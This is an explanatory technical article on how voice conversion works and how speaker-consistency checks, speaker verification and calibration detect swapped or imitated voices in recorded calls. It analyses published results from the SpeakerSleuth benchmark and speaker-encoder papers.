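# Detecting voice-converted impersonation in recorded speech: how speaker-consistency checks work and where they fail

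## Voice conversion and the questions a detector can answer

Voice conversion changes a recording so that listeners hear the same utterance in another person's voice. Researchers have worked on it since the 1980s, at first to give text-to-speech software more voices and later to alter natural speech. It has honest uses, such as hiding the identity of a speaker who wants privacy, but it can also be used for impersonation.

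The *source speaker* is the person who spoke the words, and the *imitated voice* is the voice the software is meant to produce. If someone presents the result as a recording of a particular person, that person is the *claimed speaker*. The imitated voice belongs to the claimed speaker in an impersonation, but it may be anyone's in other uses.

Imitated voices already figure in large fraud cases. In November 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice announced an indictment over the alleged theft of about $129 million from companies (*Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence*, 2026). Prosecutors allege that an accounting employee would first receive an email in the chief executive's name, then a phone or video call in which the defendants used AI to mimic the executive's voice, and then wiring instructions from a supposed lawyer (Associated Press, in ABC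 News, *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys*, 2026). It is unclear from the story whether the callers converted their own speech or generated speech from text.

### How a converter works

In a typical set-up, described in *Voice Conversion for Stuttered Speech, Instruments, Unseen Languages and Textually Described Voices* (2023), the software takes source speech, which supplies the words, and a sample of the voice to imitate. Speech combines a voice identity with linguistic content, and most modern designs try to separate the two so that they can change one and keep the other, as *An Overview of Voice Conversion and its Challenges* (2020) explains. *Eta-WavLM* (2025), a paper on removing speaker information from speech, describes a representative chain of three components.

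First, a *content encoder* turns the source recording into a representation of what the speaker said, with as little information as possible about who said it. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) describes most such encoders as a form of speech recognition. In the extreme case, the encoder produces a text transcript, which carries no timbre, but any misrecognised word is then wrong in the output. Most designers use a less definite representation than text. A common choice is the phonetic posteriorgram, which gives probabilities over speech sounds for each short slice of audio (say, 70% "s" and 25% "z"). Another is the internal values of a network trained to predict masked sounds in untranscribed speech. These representations make a changed word less likely but retain slightly more information about the source speaker.

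Next, an *acoustic model* combines the content with a description of the imitated voice. The description is often a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that software computes from a recording so that recordings of the same speaker produce similar lists. The model typically outputs a mel spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band over time.

Finally, a *vocoder* turns the chart into a waveform that a loudspeaker can play. *Expose Your Disguise* (2026) uses the names representation, mapping and reconstruction for much the same sequence.

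Early systems instead learned a direct mapping from one speaker's sounds to another's, which required recordings of both people saying the same sentences. Separating content from voice removed this requirement. That matters for fraud because few victims will have recorded the same sentences as the impostor.

### What survives the conversion

Voice conversion keeps the words of the source speech, unless the encoder makes mistakes. It also keeps most of the timing, since many converters copy the length of each speech sound from the source. The software replaces the timbre, the quality that lets a listener tell two people apart when they speak at the same pitch and loudness.

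The pitch of converted speech reflects both speakers. The most common approach, according to King, is a simple transformation that moves the source speaker's pitch into the range of the imitated voice. The converter in *End-to-End Voice Conversion with Information Perturbation* (2022) likewise keeps the source speaker's rises and falls and adjusts the range. For example, if a man's pitch climbs from 110 to 140 hertz as he asks a question, a converter that doubles every pitch value produces a climb from 220 to 280 hertz, preserving the question's melody.

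The separation is never clean, because pitch and duration carry information about both the sentence and the speaker. *vec2wav 2.0* (2024) uses content codes that lose much of the source speaker's timbre, but it reports that measurable traces remain. Its vocoder still imposes the imitated voice strongly enough to convert well. *Where Does Timbre Hide?* (2026) also finds that speaker information can survive in such codes. King calls the audible result source speaker leakage: the output voice varies somewhat with the input speaker, so every converter should work better for some pairs of people than for others.

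Speaker embeddings mostly capture cues to the physical vocal tract and little of a person's accent or habitual rhythm. Most published work on voice conversion ignores what to do when the source and target speakers have different accents. An impostor from Glasgow who converts their speech to a Londoner's voice may well keep their Glasgow vowels, and will almost certainly keep their own turns of phrase, since converters rarely change the words.

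Text-to-speech cloning can sound similar to voice conversion, but it starts from a text and, in the currently popular form, a few seconds of the target's speech. The software has to decide whatever the text leaves open, such as where to pause, which word to stress and how to pronounce an odd surname. In voice conversion, a real person makes these choices by speaking the sentence, and the converted recording keeps them. This makes conversion well suited to live calls. King cites developers' figures for the delay added by two recent systems, 50 milliseconds for DualVC 3 and 71 for StreamVC, and judges the first low enough for ordinary conversation. An impostor can then answer an unexpected question at normal speed in the target's voice.

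The boundary between the two techniques is becoming less clear, though. Some converters are a speech recogniser joined to a text-to-speech system. King can also imagine a single model that changes a few words of a genuine recording from text, alters the intonation by conversion, and splices the result back in.

### Three questions about a recording

Someone who doubts a recording needs different tools to check whether all the turns attributed to one person share a voice, whether that voice is the claimed speaker's, and whether a machine produced the speech.

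A *turn* is one uninterrupted stretch of speech by one participant in a conversation. A *speaker-consistency check* tests whether all the turns under one person's name come from the same voice, and in its simplest form it uses only the conversation itself. *SpeakerSleuth* (Lee, Pyo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for this task, distinguishes it from the older tasks of identifying a speaker from a known set and marking who spoke when. In a consistency check, the turns are already labelled by speaker, and the check tests whether the audio fits those labels.

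*Speaker verification* decides whether two recordings come from the same speaker. To check a claimed identity, it needs a *reference recording* known to be of that person. A *synthetic-speech detector* looks for signs that a machine produced or altered the speech, regardless of whose voice it sounds like. Current detectors rely heavily on faint traces that vocoders leave in the waveform.

The questions can have different answers, as an invented call shows. A clerk in a company's accounts department records a call from someone who gives the name of the finance director, Ruth Adler. The caller speaks five times and approves a payment in the fourth turn. The table lists the correct answers for five possible histories of the recording.

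| What happened | One voice throughout? | Adler's voice? | Machine-made? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adler made the call | Yes | Yes | No |
| An impostor made the call and spoke naturally | Yes | No | No |
| Adler made the call, and someone later converted turn 4 to a stranger's voice | No | All but turn 4 | Turn 4 |
| An impostor made the call through a converter that imitates Adler perfectly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
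| Adler, who has lost her speech to illness, made the call with a synthetic copy of her own voice | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows have identical answers, although one call is a fraud and the other is a legitimate work call from Adler. The example is realistic, since King traces the term "voice cloning" to work on synthetic voices for people with motor neurone disease. The clerk needs to know who is calling but has only the voice to go on. Skilled mimics could always exploit this a little, but voice conversion lets anyone with the software do it.

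In the second row, an impostor who makes no attempt at imitation passes a consistency check because one person spoke all five turns.

### A swapped turn and a matched voice

Conversion can enter a conversation in two ways, with nearly opposite consequences for anyone checking the voice.

One case is a swapped turn, where somebody converts one of a speaker's turns to a different voice. To build their test material, Lee and colleagues took dialogues in which one speaker has five turns and converted one of the five, chosen at random. In one version they used a voice of the opposite gender. In another they used the most similar voice in their pool, as measured by speaker embeddings, so that only small differences in timbre revealed the swap. They kept the words and intonation the same. They were concerned with quality control, since speech generators sometimes drift from one voice into another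 partway through a dialogue, but the same check applies to a recording that somebody tampered with. The evidence is in the recording itself, which has four turns in one voice and one in another.

In the other case, a matched voice, an impostor speaks and the software converts the speech to sound like the claimed speaker. Better conversion leaves less evidence to detect. King reports that converters designed for previously unheard voices commonly use a speaker verification model to describe the voice they imitate, and that developers score a converter by comparing embeddings of its output with embeddings of the real person's speech. Raising that score makes verification harder, whether or not the developer intends it.

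*Where Does Timbre Hide?* separates the speaker information that a classifier can measure from the similarity that people perceive. A converted voice can therefore score high with a verification model and still sound wrong to a colleague. The reverse is also possible.

Detection also depends on how much of the call the impostor converts. If every turn passes through the same converter, the turns are likely to share the same faults, and a check that only compares them with one another may find nothing even when the imitation is poor. A reference recording of the claimed speaker could still expose it. If someone splices a single converted turn into a genuine call, the genuine turns can serve as the reference, and the consistency check then works much as verification does.

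There may be an exception if, as King suggests they might, the embeddings of machine-generated speech vary from one utterance to the next in a way that those of natural speech do not. A consistency check could then detect that variation even in a fully converted call. King offers this as an idea to explore, without test results.

### False alarms, misses and thresholds

Each of these methods can make two kinds of error. For a consistency check, a *false alarm* is a consistent conversation that the method flags, and a *miss* is an inconsistent conversation that it passes. For verification, an alarm means "different speaker", and for a synthetic-speech detector, it means "machine-made".

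Many methods compute a score and then apply a *threshold*, the value at which the answer switches. Suppose a method scores each conversation by how alike its two least similar turns are, and flags the conversation if the score falls below the threshold. Here are invented scores for fifteen conversations:

- Five consistent conversations: 0.81, 0.72, 0.64, 0.55, 0.38
- Ten conversations with a swapped turn: 0.60, 0.52, 0.44, 0.35, 0.31, 0.27, 0.22, 0.18, 0.12, 0.05

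The two groups overlap, so no threshold sorts them perfectly.

| Threshold | False alarms | Misses | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 67% | 75% |
| 0.50 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 80% | 80% |
| 0.70 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0 of 10 (0%) | 80% | 70% |

The *equal error rate*, or EER, is the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally frequent. In this example it is 20%, at a threshold of 0.50, compared with 50% for guessing. The EER is useful for comparing methods because it does not depend on anyone's choice of threshold. But finding the EER threshold requires knowing which recordings are genuine, and nobody knows that for a suspicious call. A user must therefore fix the threshold in advance, and if a bad phone line lowers every score by 0.2, a threshold that worked well on clean recordings will flag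 honest callers.

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the accuracy on consistent conversations and the accuracy on swapped ones. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.70 lowers balanced accuracy from 80% to 70%, because the higher threshold flags three of the five consistent conversations. Plain accuracy stays at 80% because the set contains twice as many swapped conversations as consistent ones. Flagging every conversation would give 67% plain accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy, which is no better than guessing.

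Lee and colleagues faced the same imbalance. Their benchmark has 606 dialogues, each in a consistent version, a version with a gender swap and a version with a similar voice, for 1,818 test items in all. They define balanced accuracy as

$$\text{Bal} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\text{Acc}_{\text{consistent}} + \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{gender swap}} + \text{Acc}_{\text{similar voice}}}{2}\right)$$

A model that always answers "consistent" gets 100% on the first term and 0% on the other two, so it ends at 50%.

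Neither measure gives the share of alarms that are correct, because that share also depends on how rare converted speech is. Suppose 10 calls in 10,000 contain a swapped turn. A check that misses 20% of those calls and wrongly flags 20% of the rest would catch 8 of them and raise 1,998 false alarms.

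## How an acoustic speaker-consistency check reaches a decision

The last example used invented scores. A real check produces its scores in two steps. A neural network called a *speaker encoder* reduces each turn to an embedding, and a short formula then compares the embeddings with one another or with a reference recording. The comparison normally uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings $x$ and $y$ point in the same direction:

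$$\text{sim}(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

Identical directions give 1 and perpendicular ones give 0.

### From sound to embedding

*ECAPA-TDNN* (Desplanques, Thienpondt and Demuynck, 2020) describes an encoder that researchers still use widely and that Lee and colleagues tested along with one other. Its software first cuts a recording into overlapping 25-millisecond slices, one starting every 10 milliseconds. For each slice, it computes 80 numbers called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which summarise the shape of the spectrum. That shape depends on both the speech sound and the speaker's vocal tract. A four-second turn becomes a grid of about 400 slices by 80 numbers. The software then subtracts each coefficient's average over the clip, which removes much of the constant effect of a microphone or phone line on the spectrum.

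The grid passes through layers of filters that slide along the time axis. Each filter produces one *channel*, a value per slice that rises when the sound matches some learned pattern. In the older x-vector design, these layers could see only 15 slices at once, about a sixth of a second. ECAPA-TDNN adds a step that takes the whole recording into account. If $h_{t,c}$ is the value of channel $c$ at slice $t$ and there are $T$ slices, the network computes

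$$z=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} h_t,\qquad s=\sigma\big(W_2\,f(W_1 z+b_1)+b_2\big),\qquad \tilde h_{t,c}=s_c\,h_{t,c}$$

The squeeze-and-excitation block averages each channel over time and passes the averages through two small layers to produce a weight between 0 and 1 for each channel. Multiplying the channels by these weights lets the network reduce a channel's influence across a whole recording, for example when background noise has made it useless. When Desplanques and colleagues removed this block from their smaller model, the equal error rate rose from 1.01% to 1.27%, a larger increase than from removing any other component they tested.

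So far the output still grows with the length of the recording. The pooling layer collapses the time axis by taking a weighted mean and a weighted standard deviation of each channel:

$$\tilde\mu_c=\sum_t \alpha_{t,c}\,h_{t,c},\qquad \tilde\sigma_c=\sqrt{\sum_t \alpha_{t,c}\,h_{t,c}^2-\tilde\mu_c^2}$$

The network computes a separate set of weights $\alpha_{t,c}$ for each channel, and each set adds up to 1 over time. It can therefore weight the vowels in a sentence more heavily for one channel and the consonants more heavily for another. A last layer compresses all the means and deviations into an embedding of 192 numbers.

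The check produces 192 numbers for a one-word "yes" and for a minute of speech, but the numbers for the "yes" are based on far less evidence. This matters in conversations, where turns can be short. Lee and colleagues' test items average about 20 seconds for five turns, so an average turn lasts at most about four seconds.

### Learning to tell speakers apart

The network learns its weights by sorting clips by speaker. Desplanques and colleagues trained it on VoxCeleb2, a collection of celebrity speech from YouTube, using two-second clips from 5,994 people. The network learns one direction for each of these people and adjusts itself until a clip's embedding points towards the right one. If $\theta_j$ is the angle between the embedding and the direction for speaker $j$, and $y$ is the true speaker, training minimises

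$$L=-\log\frac{e^{30\cos(\theta_y+0.2)}}{e^{30\cos(\theta_y+0.2)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{30\cos\theta_j}}$$

During training, the 0.2 is added in radians, about 11 degrees, to the angle between an embedding and its own speaker's direction. An embedding 60 degrees away therefore counts as 71 degrees away, so the network has to group each person's clips more tightly than it would need to just to identify the right person. After training, users discard the layer that identifies the 5,994 people and keep the embeddings, hoping that whatever separates those people also separates people who weren't in the training data.

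The encoder mostly works on speakers it was not trained on. The standard test is VoxCeleb1, which contains clips of 1,251 celebrities who were not in the training data. The larger version of ECAPA-TDNN reached an equal error rate (EER) of 0.87% on the test's original list of pairs and 2.12% on a harder list with only same-sex pairs. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (Thebaud, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an EER of 8.8% on the original list for the i-vector, a statistical method that predates neural encoders.

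Training also determines which differences the encoder ignores. Desplanques and colleagues made six altered copies of every clip, with background noise, babble, echo, a faster or slower tempo, or audio compression, and kept the speaker's label on each copy. The encoder learned to treat these changes as irrelevant to identity. It was not trained to distinguish human speech from machine-generated speech, so it computes an embedding for a converted turn as it would for any other. The better the conversion, the closer that embedding will be to those of the imitated voice.

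### Starting from unlabelled speech

Lee and colleagues' other encoder, WavLM, started with a different training task. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained it without speaker labels on 94,000 hours of English audiobooks, podcasts, YouTube clips and European Parliament recordings. They hid stretches of each clip and had the network predict the sound category of each hidden slice. The categories came from automatically grouping an earlier network's internal values.

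This task alone would mostly teach the network what people say. But for a fifth of the clips, Chen and colleagues mixed noise or part of another person's utterance into less than half of the clip, and still took the correct answers from the clean original. To do well, the network has to identify the main voice and follow it, so training encourages it to represent the speaker even though nobody labelled the speakers.

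WavLM in this form produces a long list of numbers every 20 milliseconds at each of its 12 or 24 layers, and it needs further training to become a speaker encoder. Chen and colleagues took a weighted sum of the layers, fed it into a small ECAPA-TDNN in place of the spectral features, and trained the combination on the labelled VoxCeleb2 speakers. The EER on the original VoxCeleb1 list fell from 1.08% with spectral features to 0.62% with the large WavLM. The weights also showed that WavLM represents the speaker mostly in the lower layers of the smaller models and the middle layers of the large one, while the top layers serve tasks about content.

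Encoders are much worse at telling speakers apart without the labelled training. Kamel, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *InterBias-SV*, compared encoders over 17 experiments with noise, compression, accents and other difficulties. Seven encoders trained on labelled speakers had average EERs between 10% and 18%. WavLM and similar models, with their final layer simply averaged over time, had EERs between 33% and 42%, not very far from the 50% that guessing would give. Kamel and colleagues could not confirm the exact version of every model, so the figures are rough, but the gap is wide and fits Chen and colleagues' finding that the top layers mostly carry content. "WavLM" can therefore mean a good speaker encoder or a poor one, and Lee and colleagues give only the name when they describe their scoring methods.

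### What newer encoders have changed

*Kiwano* (2026), which describes an open-source toolkit for speaker verification, still divides the encoder into layers that process the sound, a pooling layer and a classification layer for training. The toolkit offers several replacements for ECAPA-TDNN's layers, including a 200-layer network and ECAPA2, which combines fine detail from narrow frequency regions with a summary of the whole spectrum. Another option, the xi-vector, also estimates how uncertain the embedding is, so a check could give less weight to a short turn such as "yes".

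Error rates on clean celebrity clips are now very low. The table lists the two older encoders alongside results from *ReDimNet2* (2026). That paper introduces a family of small encoders and compares it with W2V-BERT 2.0, a much larger network that, like WavLM, is first trained on unlabelled speech.

| Encoder | Parameters | EER, original list | EER, hard list | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
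| ECAPA-TDNN, larger version | 14.7 million | 0.87% | 2.12% | Desplanques and colleagues |
| WavLM Large with a small ECAPA-TDNN | over 316 million | 0.38% | 0.99% | Chen and colleagues |
| ReDimNet2-B6 | 12.3 million | 0.29% | 0.99% | *ReDimNet2* |
| W2V-BERT 2.0 | 587 million | 0.38% | 1.06% | *ReDimNet2* |
| W2V-BERT 2.0, with a further training corpus | 587 million | 0.14% | 0.73% | *ReDimNet2* |

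The rows differ in training and scoring details, so small gaps between them mean little. Still, an encoder with 12 million parameters now roughly matches one nearly 50 times its size when both are trained on the same labelled speakers.

More training data helps less reliably than the last row suggests. *ReDimNet2+* (2026) started from the published ReDimNet2 encoder, which had an EER of 1.60% on the original list in its own protocol, with four-second windows. A final round of large-margin fine-tuning (in Chen and colleagues' version, longer clips and a doubled angular handicap) reduced this to 0.44%. Training on several more corpora before that round reduced it only slightly further, to 0.35%. Using one large corpus alone worsened results on clean VoxCeleb1, and the paper concludes that the kind and quality of added speech matter as well as the amount.

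### Three ways to score a turn

Suppose a speaker has $N$ turns with embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_N$. Lee and colleagues compared three formulas.

The *pairwise* check takes each turn's average similarity to the speaker's other turns, and flags the turn if the average is below 0.4:

$$s_i=\frac{\sum_{k\neq i}\text{sim}(e_k,e_i)}{N-1}$$

The *centroid* check averages all the embeddings into one central point $c$ and flags a turn whose distance from that point exceeds 0.3:

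$$c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}e_i,\qquad d_i=1-\text{sim}(e_i,c)$$

The *reference* check ignores the other turns and compares each one with the embedding $r$ of a reference recording, again with a threshold of 0.4:

$$v_i=\text{sim}(e_i,r)$$

In all three cases, the check calls the conversation inconsistent if it flags any turn.

The pairwise and centroid checks are more alike than they look. If every embedding has length 1, a little algebra gives

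$$\text{sim}(e_i,c)=\frac{1+(N-1)\,s_i}{\sqrt{N\,\big(1+(N-1)\,\bar s\big)}}$$

where $\bar s$ is the average of the pairwise scores. The 1 in the numerator is the turn's similarity to itself, since the centroid includes the turn under test. The denominator is the same for every turn in a conversation, so the two checks always put the turns in the same order. They differ only in where the cut-off falls: the centroid check tolerates a lower $s_i$ in a conversation whose turns are all rather unlike one another. Lee and colleagues also ran a task without a threshold, in which a method picks the best match for a speaker from three versions of a turn. The two formulas got identical results there, as one would expect from this relation.

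### A worked example with five turns

Take Ruth Adler's call, in which someone has converted one of her five turns to a stranger's voice. Suppose her four genuine turns have a similarity of 0.6 to one another and 0.2 to the swapped turn. A genuine turn then has a pairwise score of

$$\frac{0.6+0.6+0.6+0.2}{4}=0.5$$

and the swapped turn scores 0.2. The threshold of 0.4 falls between them and isolates the swap. The table adds three variations, with the values that lead to a flag in bold.

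| Genuine turns with one another | Swapped turn with genuine turns | Pairwise score, genuine | Pairwise score, swapped | Centroid distance, genuine | Centroid distance, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 | **0.20** | 0.19 | **0.52** |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | **0.39** | **0.20** | 0.26 | **0.48** |
| 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.18 | **0.32** |
| 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

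In the second row, Adler's own turns are less alike, perhaps because they are short or she moved away from the microphone. Without the swap, all five turns would score 0.45 and pass. The swapped turn lowers the genuine turns' scores to 0.39, so the pairwise check flags all five. The clerk can correctly tell that the call contains a false turn, but not which one it is. The centroid check still flags only the swapped turn because its cut-off is more flexible.

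The third and fourth rows show how a similar voice can escape detection. At 0.42, the swapped turn passes the pairwise check but fails the centroid check. At 0.52, it passes both, although it still scores lower than any of its neighbours. A method that picked the lowest-scoring turn would identify it correctly, but a fixed threshold ignores the ranking.

A low score doesn't indicate its cause, either. If Adler delivered one turn in a panic, it might also have a similarity of 0.2 to the rest, and the first row would then describe a false alarm. Kamel and colleagues measured this kind of effect on recordings of acted emotions. Averaged over twelve encoders, the EER was 8% when both recordings were neutral and 26% when one was neutral and the other fearful. Some of the increase came from fearful speech being harder in general, since the EER was 19% when both recordings were fearful.

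The pairwise and centroid checks also depend on most of the turns being genuine. Suppose an impostor converts three of the five turns to the same stranger's voice, with a similarity of 0.6 within each voice and 0.2 between them. The three converted turns each score 0.40 and just pass the pairwise check, while Adler's two genuine turns each score 0.30. The check correctly detects an inconsistency but flags the genuine turns instead of the converted ones.

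A reference recording avoids this problem, because a swapped turn cannot affect the score of any other turn. But every score now depends on that one recording. If the reference comes from a quiet studio and the call from a car, every similarity may fall below 0.4, and the check will flag an honest caller five times. Lee and colleagues' annotators confirmed that each reference had the same acoustic environment as the speaker's turns. A bank using a two-year-old enrolment recording cannot assume that the environments match. Voice conversion that imitates the claimed speaker raises the reference score directly, and a later section covers tests of that case.

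### One flagged turn is enough

The rule that any flagged turn condemns the conversation makes false alarms add up. If a check wrongly flags a genuine turn with probability $p$, and errors on different turns are independent, it wrongly flags a consistent conversation of $N$ turns with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If the false-alarm rate per turn is $p=10\%$ and errors are independent across turns, the chance of at least one false alarm is 41% in a five-turn conversation and 65% in a ten-turn one. Keeping false alarms to 10% of conversations requires a per-turn rate of about 2% for five turns and 1% for ten. That means lowering the similarity threshold, which lets through more impostors whose voices resemble the speaker's.

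Real errors are not independent, because each pairwise score shares terms with the others and an unsuitable reference lowers all the scores together. When errors cluster in the same conversations, the total is usually smaller than the formula gives. For five turns at 10% each, it must still be between 10% and 50%.

The same rule also inflates the detection rate. Suppose a check flags a swapped turn only half the time and wrongly flags each of the four genuine turns 10% of the time. If errors are independent, it labels $1-0.5\times0.9^4$, or 67%, of the swapped conversations as inconsistent. In about a quarter of those correct verdicts, it has flagged only genuine turns. Lee and colleagues suspected something like this in their own results, because the embedding methods were much better at detecting an inconsistent conversation than at finding the turn responsible.

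### Why a threshold does not carry over

Whether a cosine similarity of 0.5 counts as a match depends on the system. In the documentation for SpeechBrain, an open-source speech toolkit, the verification function uses an ECAPA-TDNN model and a default threshold of 0.25, so it would accept two recordings with a similarity of 0.5 as the same speaker. The example code for Microsoft's *WavLM-Base-Plus for Speaker Verification*, a version of WavLM trained further on labelled speakers, uses a threshold of 0.86 and would reject a pair with the same score. According to a comment in that code, the best threshold depends on the dataset.

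Such differences arise because training pushes an encoder to place a speaker's clips closer to that speaker than to others, but leaves the overall level of the cosines largely open. For example, one encoder might give typical similarities of 0.6 for the same speaker and 0.2 for different speakers. A second encoder makes the same distinctions, but its embeddings all share a common component that accounts for 70% of their squared length. Each similarity $x$ then becomes $0.7+0.3x$, so 0.6 turns into 0.88 and 0.2 into 0.76. The ranking of pairs and the EER are unchanged, but the midpoint between the two typical similarities moves from 0.40 to 0.82, and a threshold of 0.40 would accept nearly everyone.

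Lee and colleagues used the same thresholds for both encoders. They tried values from 0.1 to 0.7 and chose compromises because the best value varied substantially among the six combinations of formula and encoder. For the pairwise and reference checks, even the highest value they tried is well below Microsoft's 0.86. Judging by the two published defaults, a shared threshold of 0.4 should be too strict for ECAPA-TDNN and too lenient for WavLM. This comparison is rough because the versions may differ and an average over four turns behaves differently from a single pair, but the measured errors do tend in those directions.

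A badly placed threshold can still cause errors, even with the low EERs reported in the encoder papers. Kamel and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold on separate development data.

Many researchers also adjust the cosines before computing the EER. Desplanques and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues, used *score normalisation*, which compares the similarity between two recordings with each recording's similarity to a set of other speakers. A voice that resembles many people then needs a higher raw cosine to count as a match. Lee and colleagues' formulas use the raw cosines.

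### What calibration would add

*Calibration* converts a score into a statement about evidence. The usual form is a log-likelihood ratio, which compares how often a score $x$ occurs for the same speaker and for different speakers:

$$\text{LLR}(x)=\log\frac{p(x\mid\text{same speaker})}{p(x\mid\text{different speakers})}$$

The two distributions have to be estimated from pairs of recordings whose speakers are known. Suppose the first imaginary encoder's scores follow bell curves centered on 0.6 for same-speaker pairs and 0.2 for different-speaker pairs, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The formula then reduces to $40(x-0.40)$. For the second encoder, whose scores span a narrower range, it is about $133(x-0.82)$. A raw score of 0.35 from the first encoder corresponds to 0.805 from the second. The formula converts both to $-2$, so the score is about seven times as likely if the speakers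 differ as if they are the same.

After this conversion, one threshold works for both encoders, and it follows from the situation. A check should answer "different speaker" when the likelihood ratio is below

$$\frac{P(\text{different})\times\text{cost of a miss}}{P(\text{same})\times\text{cost of a false alarm}}$$

If one turn in 1,000 is a swap and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is about 0.1, so the check should flag a turn only when its score is at least ten times as likely to come from a different speaker as from the same one. For the first encoder, that means a cosine below 0.34.

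This simple calibration cannot separate voices that the encoder confuses. It changes the scores' values but not their order, so the overlap and the EER stay the same. Chen and colleagues used a version that also accounts for recording quality, which can change the order because scores from poor recordings are adjusted differently from scores from good ones. They fitted it on 30,000 pairs from VoxCeleb2. Together with large-margin fine-tuning, it lowered the large model's EER on the original list from 0.62% to 0.38%.

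Calibrating single pairs also does not solve the problem of the "any turn" rule, under which each added turn is another chance for a false alarm. A developer could instead calibrate the lowest turn score from each of many known conversations, separately for five turns and for ten, so that the mapping accounts for those extra chances. The known conversations would have to resemble the ones under test.

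## Experiments with swapped turns: what speaker embeddings catch and miss

Testing these formulas requires conversations in which the false turn is already known. Lee and colleagues built 606 such conversations for SpeakerSleuth, the benchmark these formulas come from.

### Making conversations with one false turn

The dialogues come from four English collections that differ widely in how people speak and how good the recording is.

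| Collection | Contents | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Bazinga | Television series and films, such as *Friends* and *Breaking Bad* | 212 |
| AMI | Business meetings in three rooms, mostly with non-native speakers | 46 |
| Behavior-SD | Synthetic conversations with fillers and interruptions | 159 |
| DailyTalk | Studio recordings of everyday conversations between one man and one woman | 189 |

Lee and colleagues cut excerpts from each collection. In each excerpt, one person speaks five times and all the participants together take at most 20 turns. The researchers used a language model to discard excerpts that made no sense on their own. They then prepared each remaining dialogue in the three versions described earlier: untouched, gender swap and similar voice. They converted the voices with FreeVC, a 2023 system that needs only a sample of the voice it imitates.

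Three members of the research team checked the results, and at least one of them listened to each item. They rejected noisy recordings, robotic-sounding conversions, and swaps in which they could not hear two different speakers.

The benchmark has three tasks. In *detection*, a system must decide whether all five turns come from one speaker. In *localisation*, it must identify which turn, if any, doesn't match the others. For *discrimination*, Lee and colleagues removed a turn, and the system must pick the genuine recording from three candidates: the original and its two conversions. Random guessing is correct a third of the time on this last task.

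### Two encoders with opposite faults

The table shows how often each method classified a dialogue correctly in the detection task.

| Method | Consistent | Gender swap | Similar voice | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, ECAPA-TDNN | 36.0% | 88.4% | 86.3% | 61.7% |
| Pairwise, WavLM | 91.8% | 38.4% | 37.7% | 64.9% |
| Centroid, ECAPA-TDNN | 47.3% | 75.7% | 73.7% | 61.0% |
| Centroid, WavLM | 87.5% | 38.2% | 37.7% | 62.7% |
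| Reference, ECAPA-TDNN | 8.5% | 95.5% | 94.5% | 51.8% |
| Reference, WavLM | 79.3% | 32.2% | 32.6% | 55.9% |

With ECAPA-TDNN, the pairwise check catches most swaps but also flags 64% of the untouched dialogues. With WavLM, it flags only 8% of the untouched dialogues but misses more than 60% of the swaps. Using the same threshold of 0.4 for both models probably explains why the check flags too many dialogues with ECAPA-TDNN and too few with WavLM.

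The change in how many dialogues a check flags after a swap is a better measure than plain accuracy, which favours a method that flags too much because two thirds of the items contain a swap. A swap raises the share of dialogues flagged by pairwise ECAPA-TDNN from 64% to about 87%, and the share flagged by pairwise WavLM from 8% to about 38%. The increase is larger for WavLM, although ECAPA-TDNN has the higher accuracy averaged over the three versions, at 70.2% against 56.0%. Neither check responds strongly enough to a swap to make a single verdict reliable.

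The encoders also differ in how well they find the false turn. In dialogues with a gender swap, pairwise ECAPA-TDNN flagged the swapped turn 92% of the time, but flagged only that turn 22% of the time. Pairwise WavLM flagged the swapped turn 38% of the time and flagged only that turn 34% of the time. Lee and colleagues suspect that the embedding methods often classify a dialogue correctly but flag the wrong turns, which fits ECAPA-TDNN much better than WavLM. A WavLM alarm would therefore be more useful for deciding which part of a call to investigate, though WavLM rarely raises one.

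### Figures that do not match

Some of the published numbers conflict. Under the "any turn" rule, a check that flags the swapped turn also flags the dialogue, so its detection rate can't be lower than the rate at which it flags the swapped turn. Yet for centroid ECAPA-TDNN on gender swaps, the detection rate is 75.7% in the main results, while in the detailed localisation results the same method flags the swapped turn in 90.7% of dialogues. The share of consistent dialogues that it passes also differs, at 47.3% in the main results and 22.6% in the detailed ones. The two sets presumably come from different settings, or one contains a mistake.

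In an extension, Lee and colleagues used four conversion systems, and Centroid WavLM reached 73.1%, compared with 62.7% in the main results. The scores on consistent dialogues also changed, even though those dialogues contain no converted speech, so the increase may not mean that the added converters leave more evidence than FreeVC does. A different threshold or encoder version could have changed the scores on consistent dialogues. So could a different selection of dialogues, if the annotators rejected different items for each converter.

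The detailed results for FreeVC also suggest that most of the apparent improvement may have nothing to do with the converters. With FreeVC, centroid WavLM passes 90.1% of consistent dialogues and flags the swapped turn in 51.3% of gender swaps and 54.3% of similar-voice swaps. Those rates imply a balanced accuracy of at least 71% with FreeVC alone.

I would not lean on any single percentage here to within ten points.

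 The direction of each encoder's errors appears in both sets of figures and is much safer to rely on.

### Why choosing is easier than judging

The same encoders do very well when the task is only to choose among three recordings. Across the four collections, the pairwise and centroid methods pick the genuine turn an average of 99% of the time with ECAPA-TDNN and 93% with WavLM.

This is partly because the task needs no threshold, and partly because the three candidates share their words, intonation and length. If an actor whispers one line, even the genuine recording might have an average similarity of only 0.35 to the actor's other turns, while the two conversions might score 0.15 and 0.10. The whisper lowers all three scores, but the genuine recording still scores highest. In the detection task, the check compares the genuine recording's score with a fixed threshold of 0.4 and raises a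 false alarm.

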